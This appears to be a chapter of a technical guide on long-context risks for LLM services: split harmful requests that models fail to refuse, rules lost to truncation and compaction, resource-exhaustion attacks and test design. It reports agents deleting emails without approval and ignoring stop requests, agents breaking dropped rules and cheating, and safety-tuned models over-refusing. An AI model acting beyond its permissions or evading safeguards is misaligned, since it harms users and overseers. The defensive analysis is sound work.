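In the AgentHarm tests, the harmful request was stated openly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied requests that are never stated in full. For example, suppose the gardening assistant that declines other subjects is given a long document. One note in it mentions writing a limerick, another mentions trains, and the user asks the assistant to carry out what the notes describe. To decline, the assistant has to work out that the notes together ask for a limerick about trains, and then recognise that this isn't about gardening.

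The researchers split 100 harmful AdvBench requests into two to four fragments and tested 15 models with no filler and with 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler from books. As a control, they put each request into the text in one piece. The table shows the percentage of safe results for the average model and for five individual models, averaged over the different ways of splitting a request.

| Model | Whole request, no filler | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
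|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 91 | 8 | 22 |

An answer counts as "safe" here unless the judge, another language model, gave it the top score for harmfulness. Safe answers therefore include partly harmful ones as well as refusals, so the models may have refused less often than these figures suggest.

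Splitting the request lowered safety by an average of 45 points before the researchers added any filler. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13 points, nearly all of which came with the first 16,000 tokens. The effects varied widely between models. GPT-oss-120b lost only 9 points when the request was split but another 51 with filler, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became somewhat safer in the longer prompt.

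Confusion doesn't explain GPT-oss-20b's drop, though it does explain Grok 4 Fast's. Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way and checked whether GPT-oss-20b could reconstruct them. It succeeded at least 95% of the time, even with 64,000 tokens of filler. On the hardest kind of harmful split at that length, only 40% of its results were safe. The model could evidently reassemble such fragments but often failed to refuse the harmful request they formed.

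More reasoning before the answer made safe results more common, especially in long prompts. With 64,000 tokens of filler, GPT-oss-120b gave safe results 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. Without filler, the rate was 91% at the middle setting and 92% at the highest. More reasoning may help by making the model more likely to identify the harm. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning combined the fragments without identifying the harm in 72.7% of cases at the lowest setting and 13.0% at the highest. More reasoning also makes the answer much longer and slower.

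Extra safety training also helped, but it made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. In tests of two safety-tuned variants of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, SafePATH raised the share of safe results on split requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, and STAR-1 raised it to 55.0%. But the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1. These variants seem to have become more likely to refuse in general, without becoming much better at telling which inferred requests are harmful.

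### Do ordinary instructions fade as well?

Most of an assistant's rules have nothing to do with serious harm. The law firm's assistant has to cite a clause number for every claim, and another assistant may have to answer in Spanish or keep to three sentences. Such a rule can lose its effect even while it is still in the context window.

One possible cause is the model's own earlier answers. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, bad examples weakened politeness much sooner than refusal. The original Llama model still responded appropriately to at least 94% of harmful questions after four examples of harmful answers. But after four examples of an assistant insulting its users, it responded appropriately to only 58% of ordinary questions, and after 48 examples, to 4%. A rule about clause numbers, which the model reads once in the system prompt, may weaken at least as easily as politeness, which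 it learned in training.

In a long conversation, each answer becomes an example for the next. If the assistant leaves out the clause numbers once, perhaps because a question didn't call for them, it then has an example of an answer without them. The power law for harmless tasks suggests that each further omission would strengthen the pattern, but the researchers measured it with examples they had prepared, not with a model's own lapses.

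Distance from the instruction matters too. Hadeliya and colleagues compared filler placed before the task with filler placed after it. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on the harmful tasks declined faster when the filler came after the task, which left the instructions far from where the model began its answer. Similarly, distance alone lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment with masked filler. A system prompt comes before the whole conversation, so every new message moves its rules further from the next answer.

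Filler made of other instructions can hurt performance more than meaningless text. In one version of the test, the filler consisted of other tasks, and the prompt included an instruction to complete only the first task. GPT-4.1-nano did worse with this filler than with the same amount of random tokens, and it did best with extracts from novels. A conversation full of requests, corrections and half-finished jobs is probably closer to the list of tasks than to the novels.

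If distance is part of the problem, repeating a rule near the end of the prompt should help. The warnings that cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 61% to 2% came before and after the user's text, while the refusal examples that had little effect came only at the start. The two defences also used different kinds of text, so position may not explain the difference. But a reminder about clause numbers adds only a few tokens per message, and the law firm can check whether it works by counting the answers that lack clause numbers.

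None of these experiments followed a real conversation, where instructions can also change. A user who asked for clause numbers and later says "just give me the short version" may no longer want them, so an answer without them isn't always a failure. To measure whether an instruction weakens over a long conversation, a researcher needs one that still applies at the end and that nobody has withdrawn or contradicted.

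## What happens when a prompt reaches the limit of the context window?

An instruction can lose influence during a long conversation while it is still in the prompt. Once the conversation outgrows the context window, some of the text no longer fits, and the software may cut the instruction. What gets cut depends on the overflow policy, the rule by which the software rejects or shortens input that doesn't fit.

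Suppose the law firm's assistant runs on a model with room for 100,000 tokens of input, and a conversation about a lease has reached 110,000. In order, it consists of:

- the system prompt, with the rule about clause numbers (1,000 tokens)
- the user's first message, which includes "Don't send the landlord anything until I've approved it" (1,000 tokens)
- leases, letters and earlier answers (107,000 tokens)
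- the newest request, to deal with the landlord's latest letter (1,000 tokens)

| Policy | System rules | User's instruction | Newest request | Who finds out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject with an error | Not processed | Not processed | Not processed | The program that sent the request |
| Cut the beginning | Lost, unless the software protects them | Lost | Kept | Nobody, unless the software adds a notice |
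| Cut the middle | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nobody, unless the software adds a notice |
| Cut the end | Kept | Kept | Lost | Nobody, unless the software adds a notice |
| Sliding window | Lost, unless the software protects them | Lost | Kept | Nobody, unless the software adds a notice |
| Compact into a summary | Usually kept, outside the summary | Depends on the summary | Usually kept | Varies by product |

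Cutting the middle removes 10,000 tokens from the leases and letters, although it looks best in the table. If the missing text includes the clause on notice periods, the assistant may answer that the lease doesn't have one. Cutting the end is a strange choice for a chat because it removes the newest request and leaves the model to continue from half a letter. It makes more sense when software shortens a single document before adding the question, as with the building survey that stopped at page 210.

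A sliding window keeps only a fixed number of recent messages, such as the latest 40, even if the model could take more. The user's instruction about the landlord, given in the first message, drops out when message 41 arrives, but the assistant's behaviour may not change until much later, when it has something to send.

### What the defaults are

OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the Responses API, the interface through which developers' programs use OpenAI's models. As of September 2026, the API has two settings for input that exceeds the context window. By default, the request fails with an error. The "auto" setting instead shortens the input by "dropping items from the beginning of the conversation".

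OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, older documentation for one of its software libraries, instead describes "auto" as dropping items "in the middle of the conversation". If both descriptions were accurate when OpenAI wrote them, an app that used "auto" throughout would have started losing the user's first message even though its developer hadn't changed the code.

The "auto" truncation setting may also cut input earlier than it should. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum from March 2026, a developer reported that it cut any input over about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models involved. This is only one report, but a developer can check it by putting a fact at the start of a 100,000-token prompt and asking the model about it.

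In another forum post, *Responses API*, a developer reported repeatedly getting the error "Your input exceeds the context window of this model" even though the users' messages were short. The developer suspected that OpenAI's servers were adding too much conversation history or too many file-search results.

OpenAI's products also differ from one another. According to forum users, the older Assistants API had an option to keep only the latest messages, but *How to replicate last_messages truncation from Assistants in Responses API?* reports finding no such option in the Responses API. The Realtime API trims old messages in yet another way, according to a reply in *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*

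System rules can disappear even without overflow. A program can continue a conversation in the Responses API by giving the ID of the previous response, but the API doesn't carry over the instructions sent with the earlier request. If the law firm's developer sends the rule about clause numbers only with the first request, the model won't have it for the second.

Anthropic has changed how it handles overlong requests at least twice. With models before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system silently truncated a request if the prompt and the longest permitted answer didn't fit in the window together. From that model on, it returned an error instead, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. By June 2026, the API accepted such requests for Claude 4.5 and later models, and stopped the answer if it reached the limit.

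For example, a prompt of 950,000 tokens in a million-token window leaves 50,000 for the answer, even if the developer has allowed 128,000. The API reports why it stopped, but the user finds out only if the developer's program passes this on. Otherwise the answer just breaks off. (A prompt that is too long by itself still gets an error.)

Some open-source software for building agents cuts text without reporting an error. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages. It always dropped a rule from early in the conversation, and the agent then broke that rule in all 20 runs. Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages when it shortens a conversation, but that doesn't protect a rule the user gave in the chat.

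### When one component reads less than another

A service usually has several components that process the prompt, and their limits can differ. The same model can also have different limits on different platforms. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a window of a million tokens on Anthropic's API but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry.

GitLab's *Code Suggestions API returns 500 error for payloads ≥100k characters* describes a coding tool whose requests failed once a field reached 100,000 characters, although its model could take 200,000 tokens, or about 800,000 characters. The report attributes the failures to an outdated limit in GitLab's code.

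Other parts of a system can cut off a long prompt without any visible failure. A safety classifier that reads only the first 8,000 tokens of a 200,000-token prompt leaves 96% of it unchecked and can still return "safe". A search component that indexes only the opening of each document will never find a mention of asbestos on page 312. If the service logs only the first 10,000 tokens, nobody can later reconstruct the full prompt the model received.

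*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits one measure for its longest conversations, of 220,000 tokens, because they were too long for the model used for checking. The paper reports this omission, and a safety classifier should likewise report when a prompt is too long for it to check in full.

One remedy is to check the prompt in overlapping pieces. The number of checks is

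pieces = (prompt length − overlap) ÷ (piece length − overlap), rounded up

Splitting a 200,000-token prompt into 8,000-token pieces that overlap by 1,000 tokens takes 199,000 ÷ 7,000, rounded up to 29 pieces. Every passage of up to 1,000 tokens then lies entirely within at least one piece. Without the overlap, a harmful passage could be split between two pieces and look harmless in each.

The classifier now reads about 228,000 tokens instead of 8,000. False alarms also become more likely. If each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of triggering the classifier, about 25% of harmless prompts of this length will trigger it at least once. The method also misses a request whose fragments are scattered across pieces, like those that Fu and colleagues hid in long texts.

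The operator could instead refuse any prompt the classifier can't read in full. This closes the gap completely, but with a limit of 8,000 tokens the law firm couldn't use its assistant on most leases. A classifier with a longer window would be better than either remedy if the operator can afford it. Checking the answer also helps, since answers tend to be much shorter than the prompts that overflow the classifier's window.

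### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction lets a conversation or an agent's work continue past the limit. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a process in which the agent pauses while a language model summarizes the history, then resumes with the summary in place of the history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, among the products that work this way.

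Accounts differ on when compaction happens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues write in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that agent software usually waits until the window is 90% to 95% full. *Slipstream* describes systems that compact well before that, to avoid context rot. Compaction has to start before the window overflows, because the summariser has to read the history too. OpenAI's separate compaction function, for example, accepts only a conversation that still fits in the window.

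In the version that OpenAI documented in November 2026, the summary is an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The API includes this item in its output, so the developer's program can tell that compaction has happened, but the developer can't read the item to check whether a rule survived. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user's message stays in the prompt word for word beside the encrypted item. When that happens, an early instruction in the message doesn't depend on the summary.

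### The email agent that stopped asking

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an AI agent had started deleting her email without permission. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In her post, which Willison quotes, she says she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", she wrote, and during compaction the agent lost the instruction.

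Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives the same account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails.

The explanation is Yue's own, and confirming it would require the summary that the agent was working from. Losing the original instruction could plausibly explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored new instructions. Her screenshots show that she told it to stop several times within about three minutes and that it carried on. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one and wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

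Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an inbox to an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and told it not to act until instructed. After 100,000 tokens, they compacted the history and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. They ran 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary included the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

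### How much do summaries lose?

Wang and colleagues tested 15 instructions of different kinds in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, using several ways of shortening the history. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Keeping only the latest five turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start. In one set of 10,000-token conversations, about 90% survived.

These tests may exaggerate the loss. The researchers stitched many of the long conversations together from shorter ones, so a summariser could have mistaken an instruction for something left over from a finished task. They also tested 126 instructions that were already part of real programming tasks, but no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

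Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, where the summaries kept about 81% of what users had asked for. The summaries lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Stronger models and more coherent conversations probably explain much of the remaining gap between the two studies.

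A summariser seems to keep what the agent needs to continue the task, such as what to build, and to drop constraints the agent can continue without, such as which files it mustn't touch. The models dropped constraints even though Salle and colleagues' summarising prompt explicitly asked for those that should persist.

Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary starts from the last one. In a test where agents had to rebuild existing programs, the task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. (Part of this rise may reflect which runs lasted that long, since the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.)

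Task scores didn't depend noticeably on how early or how often compaction happened, so a developer who looked only at those scores wouldn't have noticed that the rules were lost. But losing the rules didn't start the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Chen tested whether seven models still followed nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, after the conversation was compacted into a summary. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in the prompt. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases. In an analysis of five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, so summaries could omit fewer rules in practice.

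How often agents broke the rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. An agent based on GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of cases after reading a summary by the same model and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for safety norms that models also learn in training, such as protecting passwords, so a standard safety test could miss the problem.

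### Is it the rewriting or the shortening?

The overview *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rules get lost because a model rewrites the history, not because the history gets shorter. It cites a study in which agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming problems as agents that used summaries, at lower cost. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost the task's rules.

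In Chen's comparison, agents broke the rules in 26% of cases after the context was summarized and in 38% after it was cut to only the most recent text. There were no violations when the cut spared the oldest turn, which contained the rule. Both summarizing and cutting can lose a rule, so the safest approach is to keep its original wording and exempt it from both.

### Keeping the rule

With pinning, the software stores important instructions separately and puts them back into the prompt, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

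A person or a program must first identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads only the user's messages and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. Agents that received it chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing between the two options.

A pinned rule can become outdated. If the user says "Go ahead and send it", a list that only grows will still contain the ban on sending. The list therefore has to be editable, but the system must then determine who may edit it. In Chen's tests, a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules led to violations in 17% of cases. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation lowered this only to 10%.

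For an action that could do serious damage, a limit outside the model is safer. OpenAI's Responses API lets a developer require approval for calls to connected outside tools, or allow only tools that read data without changing it. An email agent with read-only access can suggest deletions but can't carry them out, whatever its summary contains. Requiring approval is less convenient, and a user who has to approve 500 deletions one by one will probably stop reading them. Access settings also can't enforce many rules, such as the one requiring the law firm's assistant to cite clause numbers.

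Telling the model or the user that text has been omitted takes fewer resources. The agent software in Salle and colleagues' tests can replace an old tool result with a short note that the content has been cleared. The model then has a sign that something is missing and may be able to fetch it again. If a user's instruction is removed, it usually exists nowhere else, so the user has to repeat it.

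*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can find the errors compaction introduces from the summary alone. The software should therefore also keep the original history for comparison. The most useful notice would list the rules still in force. If the list includes "I will cite clause numbers" but omits the instruction about the landlord, the user can restore that instruction before the assistant sends anything.

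## Can an input exhaust the system or keep the model from stopping?

A prompt can fit in the context window and still use so much memory, or produce such a long answer, that the service slows down for everyone. The answer itself may be correct. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a monitor checking only answer quality can miss such an attack completely.

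### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

With full attention, the model compares each token of the prompt with itself and every earlier token. For a prompt of n tokens, each set of attention weights (an attention head) in each layer therefore needs

comparisons = 1 + 2 + … + n = n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Causal attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a 1,000-token prompt and 5 billion for a 100,000-token prompt. A prompt 100 times as long therefore needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. The other work in each layer grows only 100-fold, so the quadratic growth in comparisons matters mostly for long prompts.

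While the model writes the answer, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache in memory, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every new token. Each new token then needs only one comparison per stored token in each attention head. Fetching the keys and values often takes longer than the arithmetic, which helps explain why output tokens cost more in a long context.

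The KV cache can be enormous. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each key and each value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A prompt of 131,072 tokens takes up 40 GiB of memory before the model generates any output, on top of the memory for the model's weights. A server with 160 GiB free can hold four such prompts or 128 conversations of 4,096 tokens, so each long prompt takes the place of 32 ordinary conversations.

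Newer attention designs store less. The model in the example already saves memory by sharing each key-value head among several query heads. If it had 64 query heads, each with its own keys and values, the prompt would take 320 GiB instead of 40. Limiting how far back some layers attend reduces the cache further. If 60 of the 80 layers attended to only the last 1,024 tokens, like some layers of Gemma 4, the cache would shrink from 40 GiB to about 10. Computation in the other 20 layers would still grow with the square of the prompt length.

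Many services also offer prompt caching, which reuses the stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. Processing a second question about the same lease then takes much less computation. But keys and values depend on all the earlier tokens, so an attacker can prevent most of the reuse by changing something near the beginning of every request. Caching also doesn't shorten the answer, and the reused keys and values still take up memory while the model writes.

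### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sponge Examples* that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time or energy to process. They searched for the inputs that used the most. One of their methods was a genetic algorithm, as in AutoDAN, but it selected for inputs with high time or energy use. It could work using only measured response times, without access to the model's weights.

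Part of the extra computation came from the tokenizer. In the paper's example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but a single typo raises that to seven. A character limit therefore doesn't reliably limit computation.

The rest came from longer outputs. The table shows energy use on a graphics processor as a multiple of the energy used for natural text of the same length.

| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
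|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 characters | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Translating English to German, 15 characters | 1.55 | 27.8 |

Random text already required a lot of computation in the pronoun task, where the model only processes input. It added little computation in translation, probably because random text rarely makes the output much longer, whereas the search targeted inputs that did.

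The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service with 50-character inputs. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. That factor depends heavily on the very fast baseline, and the researchers suspected that Azure was caching some results. Six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

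### Answers that don't stop

A chatbot ends its answer by producing a special end token. Suppose the probability of this token is the same at every step. Then

average answer length = 1 ÷ probability of the end token

If the end token has a 0.5% probability at each step, the average answer is 200 tokens long, and at 0.05% it is 2,000. An attacker who makes the end token less likely can therefore lengthen the answer without changing its topic. *Chatter Attack* (2026) treats this as a search for text that maximises the number of output tokens when placed before the user's input.

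According to Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack called Engorgio made open models' outputs about 2 to 13 times as long, usually reaching more than 90% of the maximum length. Finding one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 165 seconds on one processor, and the attacker could reuse it. On fine-tuned versions of the model used to find the prompt, outputs were only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

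The paper on LoopLLM, a later attack, reports that prompts that just delay the end token reach only about 20% of the maximum length. This conflicts with the 90% reported for Engorgio, unless different models or length limits explain the gap. LoopLLM reached more than 90% by getting the model to repeat itself.

Gu and colleagues also point out that these multiples depend as much on the service as on the attack. If an ordinary answer has 200 tokens and the attack always pushes the output to the limit, the increase is 10-fold with a limit of 2,000 tokens and 640-fold with a limit of 128,000. Developers often set high limits. Of 1,455 public translation models in one study that the survey covers, 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

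### Reasoning that goes on too long

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an attacker can lengthen those steps. *OverThink* (2025) did this by placing decoy problems in public text that the models would read while working on a user's question. The models generated extra tokens working on the decoys and still answered the question correctly. The largest increase in tokens was 46-fold, or 7.8-fold when the researchers fitted the decoy to the context.

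Another attack, ReasoningBomb, led to outputs averaging 18,759 tokens, 6 to 7 times as long as those for ordinary queries. Its headline figure of 286.7 is the ratio of output length to the length of the attacker's short prompt, so any short question with a long answer would also score highly.

Agents can multiply the cost further because each step can trigger another. In one experiment, researchers changed only a tool's description, and agents then made chains of tool calls that exceeded 60,000 tokens. The cost per query rose up to 658-fold, and the agents still completed their tasks. Safety classifiers that reason before deciding are also vulnerable. Crafted text made them use 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and one poisoned document could delay other agents that shared the classifier.

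### From a long answer to a slow service

A tenfold increase in output doesn't make a request take ten times as long unless writing takes up all of the time. Gu and colleagues use the formula

total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

where f is the share of the normal time spent on the affected stage and A is how many times longer that stage takes. If writing normally takes 80% of the time and the attack makes it ten times as long, the request takes 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 times as long. For a question about a huge document, where writing may take only 10% of the time, it takes 1.9 times as long.

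Other users may barely notice an endless answer. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks that lengthen the answer work poorly against production systems. Modern servers process many requests together and start a new one whenever another finishes, so one endless answer takes up only its own share of the machine. The paper's attack instead targets the scheduler, the software that decides which request runs next.

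The survey describes an attack of this kind that fills the shared KV cache, so new requests have to wait and the server keeps interrupting the ones already running. The wait for the first token became 20 to 280 times as long. Memory may therefore be a more serious weakness than answer length for a service with many users, while an operator who pays by the token has to worry about both.

### Loops and repeated tokens

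A model can fall into a repetition loop even without an attacker, because each repeated sentence makes another repetition more likely. Random sampling sometimes breaks the loop, but if the repeated text becomes probable enough, the end token may never be likely enough to be sampled in practice.

Long runs of one token in the prompt can also disturb a model, as in Chroma's test with repeated words. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this behaviour in connection with attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention despite carrying little information. An attention head must distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant, and placing that weight on the sink is harmless.

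The way attention averages values suggests how repetition could interfere with this. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention output at that position is its own value. Suppose a marker token with value 0 comes before a run of the same word, each copy of the word has value 4, and all attention scores are equal. After one copy, the output is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. After 9 copies it is 3.6, and after 999 copies it is 3.996, almost exactly the 4 that the word would produce if it were the first token.

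If the model detects the first token partly by this pattern, it could treat late copies of the word as first tokens and turn many of them into sinks, which would send attention to the wrong places. Real scores aren't all equal, and layers also use information about position, so the example shows only why such a mistake is possible.

Repeated tokens can also slow down a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network. Identical tokens tend to go to the same experts. When the experts run on different processors, this overloads a few processors while the others wait. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which simple repetitive prompts, which the attacker didn't have to search for, made Mixtral 8x7B take about three times as long.

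### Attack or accident?

The same symptoms often occur without an attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that reasoning models can write far too much even for simple questions. Misspelled or unusual text takes more tokens. *Denial of Wallet in AI*, a blog post by the security company Prompt Security, adds that faulty software may cause an agent to keep retrying a failed call or two agents to keep handing the same task back and forth.

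You can therefore infer little about intent from one request that uses a lot of compute. As with suffix searches, a pattern across an account's requests is better evidence, such as hundreds of slightly different prompts that each run to the maximum length. Suspending the account makes sense in that case, but suspending a customer whose agent got stuck fixes nothing. A resource limit should stop both without anyone having to tell them apart, which is useful because ReasoningBomb evaded the detectors in its own tests at least 98.4% of the time.

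OWASP, an open-source community that publishes security guidance, puts attacks and accidental overuse under one heading in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The heading covers service outages and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the operator's bill. It also covers copying a model through large numbers of queries, which is a rather different problem.

The risk rose from tenth on the 2025 list to sixth in 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The new entry focuses on requests that cost the attacker almost nothing but cost the operator a lot. The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incident data, so sixth place mostly reflects expert concern rather than how often such failures happen.

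### Limits and what they sacrifice

| Protection | What it limits | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prompt length, in tokens | Reading work and memory | Questions about long documents |
| Maximum answer length | Writing work | Long but legitimate answers |
| Maximum reasoning length | Work before the answer | Accuracy on hard questions |
| Time limit | How long a request can run | Valid answers on a busy day |
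| Loop detection | Repetitive output | Legitimate repetition, such as a table full of zeros |
| Budget per user | One account's total use | Heavy but honest users |
| Fair scheduling | How long other users wait | Speed for users with large requests |

A limit works only if software enforces it. In one study, telling a model to reason briefly shortened answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics, but the model can fail to follow the instruction. Extra training can also shorten reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum either. A reasoning limit is especially hard to choose because the operator must set it without knowing how difficult the next question will be.

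Usage budgets should count tokens rather than requests, because a limit of 60 requests an hour counts a greeting and a million-token prompt the same. Fair scheduling should count tokens too. If the server allocates turns among users by tokens processed, a short question doesn't have to wait for another user's long documents. The total work stays the same, so scheduling doesn't reduce the operator's bill.

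An attacker with many accounts can get around a per-user budget. Gu and colleagues describe a test of this attack on a system that answered easy image queries on a small device and passed uncertain ones to a larger model. Adding a limit shared by all unverified users cut the response time for the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then rejected 52.1% of unverified users' legitimate requests that needed the larger model, up from 2.8%.

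Limiting each step doesn't limit the whole job. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, writes the maximum of 4,000 tokens in each, and rereads everything written so far each time. It writes 800,000 tokens in total and reads 4,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 79.6 million. Prompt caching would avoid much of the repeated work, but the agent also needs a limit on the whole job.

### When the limit causes the failure

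A hard limit on length can make a slow answer wrong by cutting it off. Suppose the law firm's assistant has to list 40 payments from a lease in JSON, a format other software can read, and the answer reaches its maximum length during the 27th payment. A strict program rejects the incomplete list, so somebody can discover the problem. Another program may add the missing brackets and accept the list. The firm then has 27 payments instead of 40, and if the cut fell inside the number 250000, the last payment might be recorded as 250.

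Rejecting the incomplete list can also cause trouble if the program automatically retries with the same limit. It will probably get another incomplete list, and three retries make the request cost four times as much. If reasoning counts towards the limit, the model can reach it before writing any of the answer.

Larger systems have the same tradeoff between delay and missing results. In one experiment, an attack targeted a chain of several models that already had protective limits. The system either slowed from 0.578 inputs per second to 0.006 or discarded 96.7% of its data.

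To avoid this problem with the lease, the program should check why the answer stopped before using any of it, and should never repair an answer that hit the length limit. It can also ask for ten payments at a time, so that a truncated answer loses at most one batch. If the assistant first states how many payments the lease contains, the program can compare that number with the length of the finished list and tell the user when some are missing.

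## What should a test of such input check?

Many of the failures described so far happen outside the model, in the code that prepares the prompt or in a filter that checks only part of it, so a test has to cover the whole service. The law firm's assistant, which has room for 100,000 tokens of input, can again serve as an example.

Official guidance helps with parts of such a test. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated testing, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* excludes red-team testing (deliberately trying to break a system). Its advice on sampling and grading still applies to suffixes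 and long prompts, but the developer has to design the inputs.

### The input grid

Each test prompt combines a length, a position for the key text, a type of filler and a task.

| Factor | Values for the law firm |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 2,000; 25,000; 50,000; 99,999; 100,000; 100,001 |
| Position of the key clause | Beginning, middle, end |
| Filler | Similar leases, unrelated text, random tokens |
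| Task | Find a notice period, compare two clauses, list payments as JSON, decline a harmful request |

The last three lengths are one token below the limit, exactly at the limit and one token above it. Two extra tokens in 100,000 can hardly affect a model, so if the results change abruptly there, the surrounding software is almost certainly responsible. A program that drops whole messages may lose thousands of tokens because the prompt was one token too long. To see what it dropped, the tester can put a different code word at the start, middle and end of the text and ask the assistant to list them.

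These tests need exact token counts from the service's own tokenizer, and the counts must include the system prompt and chat template. Any component with a lower limit, such as a safety filter that reads at most 64,000 tokens, needs its own three test lengths.

The table gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 combinations. Running each one 300 times would take 64,800 runs and about 4 billion input tokens, which would cost up to $41,000 at $10 per million tokens. It makes more sense to run each combination ten times first, for about $1,400, and then do 300 runs only where failures appear or would be most serious. Ten runs reliably find only common failures, since a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. For comparison, Chroma used 8 lengths and 11 positions in its needle tests and made 194,480 model calls.

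The filler needs checking too, because it may also contain an answer. If another lease in the prompt gives a notice period for the same property, an answer marked wrong may be correct. Before adding its needles, Chroma searched the filler for the ten passages closest in meaning to each question and had people check that none contained an answer. It also removed 38 questions from its chat-history test because they were ambiguous or had no answer.

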